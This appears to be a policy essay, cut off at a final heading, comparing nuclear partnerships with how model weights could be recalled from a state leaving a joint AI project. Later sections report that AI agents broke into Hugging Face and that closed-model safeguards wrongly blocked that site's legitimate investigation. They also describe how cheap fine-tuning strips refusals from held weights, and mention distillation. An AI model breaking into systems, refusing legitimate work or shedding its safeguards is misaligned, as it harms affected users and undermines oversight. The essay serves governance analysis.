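# Can AI Know-How Be Recalled? Frontier AI and Nuclear Weapons Compared

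## What recalling know-how means, and what a joint AI project would share

Know-how is everything a state needs to build and use a technology apart from the materials and machines: documents, software, trained models and human skill. States that develop a strategic technology together share know-how, and some of these partnerships end. The United States, Britain and Canada worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that ended most of the exchange. The Soviet Union helped China develop a bomb in the late 1950s, then withdrew its advisers in 1960. Britain tested its own weapon in 1952, and China did so in 1964.

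Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, could bring the same problem back. Several researchers have proposed a joint AI project, in which a number of governments would own and oversee the development of a frontier model. No group of governments is publicly known to run one, so any account of how such a project would break up is inference. Suppose a state spends three years helping to build a frontier model, contributing money, chips and engineers, and then leaves. It may still have a copy of the model on a disk in its capital, notes on how the project trained it, a few dozen people who did the work, and a data centre on its own soil. But it gets nothing the remaining members make after it leaves. Which of the things it still has could those members take back, make useless, or leave to become outdated?

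### Return, denial and ageing

Recalling know-how means ending a former partner's benefit from it, which can happen in three ways. *Return* means that the former partner verifiably no longer has the know-how. *Denial* means that the partner still has it but lacks a key, material or machine needed to use it. *Ageing* means that the partner can still use the know-how, but its value falls as others move ahead.

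Suppose a bookkeeper stops paying for tax software. The program stays on her laptop, and the vendor can't check whether she deleted it or made a backup first, so return fails. Denial still works, because the program checks for a valid licence when she opens it, finds none and shuts down. If the vendor had sold her a version without a licence check, she could keep using it for years, though its tax tables would grow more out of date each spring.

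The example also shows the weakness of each kind of recall. Return requires proof that no copies remain. An inspector can count machines in a warehouse, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and nobody can search every drive in a country. Denial works only while the missing piece stays missing. A bookkeeper who finds a cracked licence key can use the software again, and a state with a warhead design but no fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) has a usable design as soon as it gets some. Ageing depends on the job. Old tax tables are wrong for this year's return, but a bookkeeper who only wants to redo last year's can keep using her copy indefinitely.

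None of these methods lets the vendor take back what she learned about tax by using the program. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as a blueprint or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and pass on mainly through personal contact, such as a welder's feel for the metal or a surgeon's dexterity.

The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge can help or hurt a departing state. Explicit knowledge can cross a border in an afternoon, but its owner can also encrypt it or keep it in one building. Tacit knowledge moves slowly because people have to carry it, but no one can encrypt it or demand it back from an engineer who has gone home. The departing state may also lack tacit knowledge, and a full set of documents may be of little use to a team that has never done the work. Even an experienced team loses its skill if it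 stops practising.

### How a model is made and run

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers called the model weights. The program converts text into numbers and combines them with the weights by multiplying and adding, layer after layer. The result is a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. A specialist could rewrite the program from scratch, but nearly all of what the model can do comes from the weights.

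At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training software feeds the model some text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

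To train a model, developers choose and clean the data, fix the model's size and layout, set how fast the weights change, and keep thousands of chips working on a single calculation while individual chips fail. These choices and methods make up the training recipe. Much of it is explicit, in the form of code, settings and records of past experiments. Some is tacit, such as an engineer's sense of which jumps in the error will pass and which will ruin the run.

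Compute is the chips, and the calculation they perform. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for the main stage of training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The six has a simple origin. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Running the finished model, which is called inference, needs only the prediction, so each token costs about $2N$. For a made-up model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data, training comes to $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and inference to $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token. The model would have to read or write some 30 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training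 did. (In many recent models only part of the weights is active for any one token, and $N$ then counts the active part.)

A state that leaves with the weights therefore doesn't have to pay for training, the most expensive step, because the pool has already paid for it. It still has to pay for inference, and that cost depends on how much it wants to use the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its economic case for pooling compute on the same difference between training, which is a large fixed cost, and inference, which costs more as the number of users in each country grows.

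### Two proposals for a joint project

What a state could take with it when leaving a joint project depends on what the project let it hold. The most concrete plan for such a project is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the demanding sense of AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the body through which the United States and its allies owned the first global satellite communications network, and its working name is "Intelsat for AGI".

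The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the project's rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, though companies would get no vote. Half the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development, and members would promise not to train any model above $10^{27}$ FLOP outside the project without approval, a limit roughly 170 times the training compute of the made-up model above.

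The project itself would own the intellectual property, including the models. If a state kept a copy, the remaining members would therefore have a legal claim to demand its return, but that claim would not help them determine whether the state still had a copy.

The draft treaty attached to the note has no article on withdrawal, suspension or expulsion. Forethought does guard against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists, by proposing kill switches for every founder's leadership and that each founder hold part of the encrypted weights. But it has no such provisions for an ordinary departure by a smaller ally. The text leaves undecided whether a member may leave at all, what happens to its equity, who controls a project data centre on its territory, whether its nationals may go home and work on a rival model, and whether its promise about large training runs still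 binds it after it leaves.

Some of this can be inferred from the rules for outsiders. A state that left would presumably become a non-member. If it refrained from large unauthorised training runs and from attacks on members, it would count as "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits and paid remote access to some of the project's models, with the weights staying on the project's machines. It would still lose the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. If it started a large unauthorised run, it would be excluded from AI-related trade altogether. On this reading, a departing member would face pressure from denial, through limits on its chips and access, and from ageing, through its exclusion from newer models.

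The rules on expulsion are less clear. The draft treaty makes "enforcement" a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. The other members could never reach that figure if the United States opposed them. The United States could reach it alone if companies bought the whole 23% on sale and only shares that carry a vote were counted. Its share would then be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The main text of the note would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text omits that condition.

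It is also unclear how much technical knowledge members would receive during membership. Members of the original Intelsat had free access to all its inventions, technical data and information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The same report suggests that an AI version might give founders full technological access and later members less. The 2026 treaty text lists profit, influence and chips among the benefits of membership, but not technical data. Hired companies would do the development, so their staff would probably gain most of the tacit knowledge. A member government might leave with little beyond the hardware on its soil and its part of the encrypted weights, though a member that was home to one of those companies would be in a far better position.

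Members are likely to leave when terms are renegotiated. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Under the definitive agreements of 1973, the US share could not exceed 40%. Forethought's draft copies this two-step design, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the members would have shared whatever know-how they were going to share, and any exit terms would have to cover it.

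The other proposal would give members much more know-how. It comes from Abecassis and colleagues, in a memo whose lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They address "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent, data and infrastructure but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They propose pooling compute, talent and data in a partnership with a few core facilities and further computing sites spread across the members. They estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. They also project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that the method behind the cost figures has significant limitations.

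The part of the memo most relevant to recall is its plan for talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the plan is to "call home" a large part of them to work side by side. Working side by side is close to ideal for passing on tacit knowledge. But many of these researchers would have joined partly out of attachment to their own countries, and a country that left the project could appeal to the same attachment.

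The sharing terms support the same conclusion. The memo argues that any agreement must protect what members bring and provide for sharing what they develop together, including industrial secrets as well as patents. The secrets matter more, because leading AI developers rely on them and file few patents for their crucial methods. A patent is public, and its owner can sue over its use. A secret that a partner has legitimately learned is much harder to police, because a court would first have to find out what the partner's engineers are doing.

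The memo leaves the founders to decide whether members would hold the weights. They could license the models, run them centrally and give members access, release them openly, or combine these. With central hosting, a departing member loses access as soon as it leaves. Open release gives everyone a copy, so the weights could not be recalled. Licensing, which the memo assumes for illustration, might or might not give members a copy. The memo's notes suggest that members might run inference and specialised further training at their own facilities. If they did so with the full model, each facility would have a working copy and the chips to run it. The memo contains no exit terms either.

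### Steps by governments since October 2026

Some governments have since moved partway toward a joint project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion for its first phase, including €800 million that private partners have committed over five years. The states plan to add 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, which equals about 11,400 processors running around the clock. That is a little under half the 24,000 processors that Abecassis and colleagues list for the German supercomputer Jupiter.

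The plan for EFAI includes the pooled compute and shared research staff of a joint AI project, but the laboratory seems too small to train a frontier language model, and its founders say they are aiming at research beyond such models. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states is to own the laboratory, that neither body exists yet, and that the launch document sets no licence terms for results, models or weights. If the founders keep their promise of open science, a state that left would lose little explicit knowledge, because the laboratory would have published it, but it would lose its claim on the other members' processors.

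Other steps taken that autumn involved less sharing. Canada joined Europe's supercomputing network in late October, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, so Canadian researchers can apply for time on Jupiter. Ottawa also said it would put up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars into Cohere, a Toronto developer that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, but Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* quotes the prime minister as saying the investment is on a commercial basis. The appeal that the French presidency announced on 9 November, backed by other governments and several AI companies, concerns independent testing and incident reports, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and involves no joint development. EFAI is the project most worth watching for exit terms, because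 its founders still have to set up both legal bodies before operations begin, which they plan for the second quarter of 2027.

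## What nuclear partners kept after cooperation ended

Three nuclear partnerships broke up before the junior partner had a bomb, and each junior partner built one anyway. Britain lost American help in 1946 and tested in 1952. Moscow promised China a sample bomb in 1957, broke the promise in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960. China tested in 1964. France agreed in 1957 to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona. Around 1960 Charles de Gaulle's government moved to end official help, but French companies continued under existing contracts. Israel has never acknowledged having a weapon. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), tentatively dates its first one to about 1968.

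Those dates put the bomb six years after the break for Britain, four or five for China and about eight for Israel. The gaps don't measure how much each break slowed the work, since nobody can say how fast the three would have gone with continued help. The list is also biased, because it leaves out any state that gave up after losing its partner. Still, in all three cases a senior partner tried to stop helping, and we can ask whether the junior partner still had the published physics, the weapon designs, the practical skill, the production plants and the fissile material afterwards.

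### Physics and designs

Nobody could take back the physics, because the United States had published much of it. In 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project, partly to inform public debate and partly to prevent wild speculation. Later publications, official and unofficial, went much further. In 1979 the Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but failed. According to MacKenzie, the attempt drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. The physics hasn't gone out of date either, since uranium behaves as it did in 1945.

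Designs are easier to keep secret than physics, but just as hard to recall once they leak. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans would test in July, as MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). Britain jailed Fuchs in 1950, but the Soviet Union still had the documents. Technical documents can also stay useful for decades. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) mentions a 1960 report that later helped Iraqi scientists with centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

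In 1964 US officials tried to find out how far a country could get toward a bomb design without any secrets. The Nth Country Experiment, named for the question of how many countries would end up with the bomb, ran at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), Livermore hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, choosing them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They could use only unclassified sources. When they wanted to run a test, they gave a written description to an intermediary, who took it to experienced bomb designers. The designers, whose names the three never learned, calculated what would have happened and sent back the result.

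The physicists began in a university library, where they found a great deal of material from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. They submitted a design in 1967, after about three years of part-time work. A weapons designer at Livermore later told them that their bomb would have had a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice from the time, published by the National Security Archive, also describes the design as workable.

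The official evaluation is harder to check. The Department of Energy released the 1967 summary report in the 1990s with heavy cuts. According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003), the department removed the specific conclusions about whether the design was practical. It also removed the whole list of unclassified publications the physicists had read, because it could no longer withdraw the publications themselves.

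The result has two important limits. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that a design on paper is a very long way from safely producing the fissile material, shaping the parts and assembling the device. The physicists also had help that a real programme would lack. Each time they asked for a test, experienced people worked out a reliable answer for them, whereas a country on its own would have to build the apparatus, run the experiment and decide whether to believe the reading. The experiment is therefore good evidence only that a few capable novices could reach a plausible basic design from public sources. If so, even a senior partner that recovered every blueprint would have left its former partner with only a few years of design work to redo, which the former partner could do while it built its plants.

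### Whether practical skill can be lost

The strongest case for the opposite view, that know-how itself is a serious barrier, comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They grant that written knowledge held in enough libraries will survive anything short of social collapse. But they argue that weapons also depend on tacit skill, which people lose when they stop practising and which dies with them if they train no successors. If every country stopped designing and making weapons for long enough (the book version of the argument suggests two generations), the skill might disappear. People could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent it with much of the original trial and error, because copying the old plans would not be enough.

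The argument depends on how much of the work is tacit, and the history of Los Alamos is part of the evidence. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend not to bother joining, because once the plutonium arrived the rest would be easy. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had barely considered.

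MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and had given up. Designers relied on large computer programs but didn't think the programs captured all the physics, and they were pleased when a prediction came within 25% of the measured yield. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country ranged from about fifty to seventy in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976.

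MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this testimony. Many of their interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that weapon design depends on skills nobody can write down is a good argument for more tests. The interviewees had also spent their careers on very compact, highly tuned weapons, in which small errors matter a great deal. One source told them that the physics of larger and simpler weapons is "quite forgiving". A new nuclear state, or a partner that had just lost its help, would start with these simpler weapons.

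The United States, which stopped nuclear testing in 1992, provides a partial check on whether such skill decays. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) describes how President Clinton ordered the weapons complex to stay ready to resume testing within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the test site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. Even so, a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired associate director of Los Alamos said the country would have to reinvent the testing process. If a rich state that wants to keep a skill can lose much of it in thirty years, MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about the mechanism.

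But the United States kept its weapons after it lost the ability to test them. In a 2012 account that Ritchie summarises, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described the laboratories' response to the end of testing as repair. The government spent heavily on simulation and new experimental facilities, and the laboratories reorganised their expertise around them. On this account, knowledge does need constant upkeep, as MacKenzie and Spinardi say, but an organisation with money and a reason to continue can replace one way of knowing with another. Ritchie wants disarmament to last, and so has reason to hope for uninvention, but concedes that a disarmed state willing to bear any cost and delay could probably rebuild its weapons.

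The larger difficulty for a senior partner is that uninvention requires the people with the skill to stop using it. Britain, China and Israel continued their programmes after their partnerships ended, and their people became more skilled. Skill might fade in a state that lost its partner and let its programme lapse, but the main cause would be the decision to stop, not the loss of the partner.

### What missing skill cost

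Dennis reviews the histories of several nuclear weapons programmes in *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a programme, but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

Livermore is his most striking example. It opened in September 1952, and its designers had access to all the written knowledge Los Alamos had produced. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

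The case is less clear than the story makes it sound. Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying new materials and techniques, as Dennis acknowledges. The two laboratories were also on bad terms, so newcomers could read the documents more easily than they could talk to the people who had written them. The failures therefore say little about how Livermore would have done with a proven design. MacKenzie and Spinardi add an awkward fact for their own side: up to the time they wrote, the first test by every other country seemed to have worked. (North Korea's, in 2006, produced a much smaller explosion than expected.)

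The Soviet Union did copy the American bomb, because its designers decided that this was safer than relying on their own design. Stalin gave them whatever they asked for, but they still took four years from receiving Fuchs's material to the test in August 1949, slightly longer than the original project. When Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the weapon work, asked for seventy people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments despite having the stolen documents. The documents did let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

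The Soviet Union spent those four years building an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, so missing skill cannot explain all of the time it took. The British programme helps separate the two causes. Britain also started from the American design, and several of its scientists had worked on the original at Los Alamos, so it had the personal experience that the Soviet team lacked. Yet it took five years, from 1947 to a test in 1952 by MacKenzie and Spinardi's dating. If lack of experience were the main constraint, Britain should have been faster. The pace probably depended mostly on industry and political priority, with skill mattering less than either.

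Pakistan's case is harder to interpret. Dennis writes that, if news reports are right, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and this made very little difference to how quickly Pakistan developed its own weapon, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. That would be good evidence that skill matters, and evidence against the idea that fissile material is all a state lacks, since Pakistan apparently had some. But the reports go back to A.Q. Khan, the engineer who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and had his own reasons for telling the story as he did. Two bombs' worth of uranium is also not much for a state that wants an arsenal, so Pakistan needed its own enrichment plants either way. Khan had learned about enrichment while working at Urenco, a European company that had no way to take that knowledge back.

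Libya had the money but hardly anyone who could have used what it was buying. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for making nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have run one, and notes that Muammar Gaddafi had a record of buying advanced arms that his own forces couldn't operate. If the system had arrived, Libya would have depended on Khan for every skill needed to put a weapon together. The full system seems never to have arrived, so Libya doesn't prove that a state with a complete plant and no experts would fail. But it illustrates how a supplier can have power over a client that needs the supplier's people to run the equipment, because the client can't use it after they leave.

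That power lasts only until the client has trained its own people, and Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states have nearly always done so. They sent their own scientists abroad in the early years, often under a civilian energy programme, and brought them back to teach others. They rarely recruited foreigners for important work. South Africa sent students overseas in the early 1960s, some of them under Atoms for Peace. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one of them later ran the country's atomic energy board. South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, which it dismantled around 1990. The United States had taught these people openly and for peaceful purposes, and could not take back what they had learned.

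Carrigan also describes how a gap in skill set Iran back. Iran had all the information and materials it needed to make centrifuges, but many of its machines kept breaking. Its engineers eventually traced the problem to a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts, the kind an experienced colleague would have caught on the first day. She estimates that Iran lost some machines and probably some weeks. Many such problems arise in a weapons programme, and together they can add years of delay, but each is the sort of problem a competent team eventually solves for itself.

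### Production plants

A plant is easier to act against than a skill because it has a location, but it usually stands on the partner's soil, so the supplier can rarely remove it. The supplier can refuse to finish the plant or to deliver spare parts. At Dimona even this refusal was incomplete, because the French companies stayed on.

Owning the equipment also doesn't mean being able to run it. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Iraq was among the more successful buyers of nuclear equipment, yet when it was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War, it was still learning to use what it had bought and had not made enough material for a single bomb. Iraq had put part of its effort into calutrons, electromagnetic machines from the 1940s that the United States had found painfully slow. Dennis thinks Iraq might eventually have built a bomb this way, but never many.

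Outsiders who have stopped a plant from working have generally used force or sabotage. Dennis mentions Israel's air raid on an Iraqi reactor and Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked the controllers of Iran's enrichment centrifuges. Both are forms of denial, and neither removed what the engineers knew. Replacing a plant takes a long time even for a state with ample knowledge. When the United States closed its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado around the end of the Cold War, it had to stop producing a warhead for its submarine missiles, even though it had been making nuclear weapons longer than any other country and still had all of the designs and many of the people. Ritchie reports that officials estimated it would take at least twelve years to move the lost capabilities elsewhere.

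### Why fissile material is the gate

MacKenzie and Spinardi, who put the most emphasis on tacit skill, still call control over fissile material the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The material is scarce because it doesn't occur naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a state has to raise that share greatly to use the uranium in a weapon. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then separate it chemically from highly radioactive spent fuel.

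Both routes are slow. After a year of operation, the enormous American uranium plants of the Second World War had produced only enough for the Hiroshima bomb, and a second uranium bomb would not have been ready until January 1946. Both routes are also hard to hide, since they need large buildings, unusual equipment and imports that suppliers can monitor, though a modern centrifuge plant is much smaller than the wartime plants. Without the material, a state cannot build a bomb, whatever else it has learned. In AI the closest counterpart is compute, because nobody can run a model without chips.

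Fissile material can also be accounted for, because a state that gives up a kilogram has a kilogram less. No kind of knowledge has this property. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium at lower enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the holder would have to enrich it further.

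The accounting itself resembles a stocktake in a shop. For a given period, inspectors and plant operators work out

$$\text{MUF} = (B + R - S) - E$$

where $B$ is the material present at the beginning, $R$ what the plant received or produced, $S$ what it shipped out or used up, and $E$ what the inspectors find at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". In an honest plant with perfect instruments it would be zero. Real instruments have errors, and in a big plant the errors are big too. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For this reason the IAEA doesn't rely on arithmetic alone, and also uses seals, cameras and visits.

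Return can work with this kind of accounting. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia removed highly enriched uranium from retired warheads, diluted it and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. That uranium is no longer available for weapons, which both sides could verify by weighing and sampling it. No one has devised a comparable check for a blueprint. However, Russia agreed to the deal and was paid for it, so the deal does not show what a hostile former partner would do. Waiting for the material to decay does not help, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Advances in other states' weapons do not help much either, because a 1945-type bomb can still destroy a city, and a state that wants to deter an attack may need little more.

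A state denied fissile material can make its own if it has people with the right training. Carrigan raises this objection to policies that guard the material and ignore the training. All three junior partners made their own material after cooperation ended. Britain made plutonium in its reactors at Windscale, and Israel made it at Dimona. China finished an enrichment plant at Lanzhou that it had begun with Soviet help. IAEA inspections could not have stopped them, since the agency didn't exist until 1957 and its comprehensive inspections began only in the 1970s.

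On this evidence, a cutoff withheld whatever the senior partner had not yet handed over. China did not receive the sample bomb, Britain lost access to American research after 1946, and Israel lost some of France's official help. I have found no sign in these cases that a cutoff removed knowledge the junior partner already had.

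## Model weights: copying, keeping and running them

Model weights have no exact nuclear counterpart, because they are both the finished product and a computer file that anyone with access can copy. In a nuclear programme, a spy can photograph a blueprint in an evening, but the weapon still has to be built. A state that left a joint AI project with the weights would have something closer to a working warhead than to a blueprint. It could make a second copy within hours at almost no cost, though it would still need chips to run the model.

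### The size of the file

Take a model with a trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. At one byte each they take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a phone. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second the transfer takes

$$t = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 2 hours 13 minutes. A 10-gigabit connection needs about 13 minutes. These are best cases, since few connections run at their full rated speed. Storing each weight in two bytes doubles the times, and squeezing it into half a byte halves them, usually with some loss of quality.

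By comparison, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The owner can slow a transfer by capping the outgoing connection. At 1 megabit per second, the same file would take 93 days to send, which gives someone time to notice. But a cap wouldn't stop an engineer from carrying the file out on a drive. It also wouldn't help if a member had been running the model in its own data centre, because the project would already have sent that member the file.

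### Why nobody can prove that a copy is gone

Nuclear inspectors can keep track of plutonium by taking stock of it because plutonium doesn't multiply. Model weights can be copied at any time without a new delivery, and returning one copy doesn't remove the others.

Suppose a departing member invites inspectors in. They find the weights on three servers and calculate a checksum, a short number worked out from the whole file that in practice matches only if two files are identical. It matches the checksum of the project's model, so they know what they have found. They then watch technicians wipe the servers, which shows that those three copies are gone. There may be a fourth on a drive in a ministry safe, but the inspectors' measurements at the servers would be the same whether or not it existed. Plutonium measurements can also be off, by 80 kilograms a year in the large plant described earlier,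 but inspectors know roughly how big that error is and can reduce it with better instruments and more visits. With copies they have no total to check against, so although an inspection can prove that a state has the weights, it can never prove that none remain.

Finding a model in use is not much easier than finding its file on a disk. Changing a single weight changes the file's checksum, so an altered copy no longer matches the original. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares Chinese AI models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks. Removing that physical equipment took years and a $5 billion programme. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and the committees consider the resulting versions far harder to trace than hardware.

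Researchers are trying to mark weights with hidden patterns and to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was derived from another model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making such marks survive modification is an open problem. Even a perfect mark would help only someone who could examine the model or its output, and a state running the model inside its own ministries would not have to show either to anyone.

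The best evidence that a member has no hidden copy of the weights would be a complete record of who had read the file since training ended. A project could keep such a record if the weights had never left machines it controlled. But the record would show that the member had never held its own copy, not that it had returned one.

Access to a model is much easier to end than possession of its weights. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, a paper on data protection, that nobody can withdraw weights once they have shared them, whereas the provider of a query service can shut it off, although users keep the answers they already have. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally posted a private key online that let anyone query at least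 60 of the company's unreleased or internal models. The key still worked almost two months after a security firm had warned the employee. But a company can cancel a key, and this one let people query the models without giving them the weights.

### What a holder can do with the weights alone

Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model indefinitely, without the developer's permission or knowledge. This proved useful in July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

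The holder can also adapt the model by training it a little further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning. A government might fine-tune a model on its military manuals, or on court judgments in its own language. This costs far less than the original training because the model already has most of the ability it needs.

The same method removes safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but that training changes the weights only slightly, so a holder can largely undo it by training the model on a small set of examples in which it complies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several early demonstrations, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. That model is now old, but the problem has persisted. The UK AI Security Institute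 found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). For a recent and much more capable model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars, which any government could easily afford. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model that no longer refuses.

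*The Open-Weight Paradox* fairly objects that closed models have this weakness too. Researchers have stripped the safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. The difference is still large for recall, because a developer can cut off access to an altered closed model by closing the customer's account, but can't take back a copy that someone holds and has altered themselves.

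Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one defence that lasts longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. A joint project could use it to make sure that no member left with a model containing much information about, for example, enhancing viruses. A departing member would still have the model's general abilities, such as programming and research, which would be the reason for building it and probably the main reason for keeping a copy.

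Finally, the holder can use the model to train other models. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. People can also do this through a paid service, but the provider may notice and cut them off. A holder with a private copy can generate as many outputs as their chips allow.

### What the weights leave out

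Weights are the result of training and contain no record of how it was done. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data, the training code and their notes on what failed. Meta, for example, releases its Llama models with only the code for running them. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, but cannot work out from them how it was originally trained. To build a larger model with a different architecture, they largely have to start again.

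A separate copy of the weights also does not receive later versions. When the developer of a hosted model finds a flaw, it can correct the model for every user at once, but a separate copy keeps the flaw until its holder finds and fixes it. This could matter more between former partners than between strangers, because the remaining members would have the identical file and could spend as long as they liked searching it for inputs that make it fail or leak information. If a departing state relied on the model in its defence ministry, its former partners could study that system's weaknesses. This is an inference, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar method, in which attackers use open models to find weaknesses in closed models that resemble them.

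Someone who has the weights may still be unable to use them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release policy, treats the time between getting weights and using them effectively as a separate delay. For a very large AI model, that delay depends mostly on chips.

### Leaks and open releases

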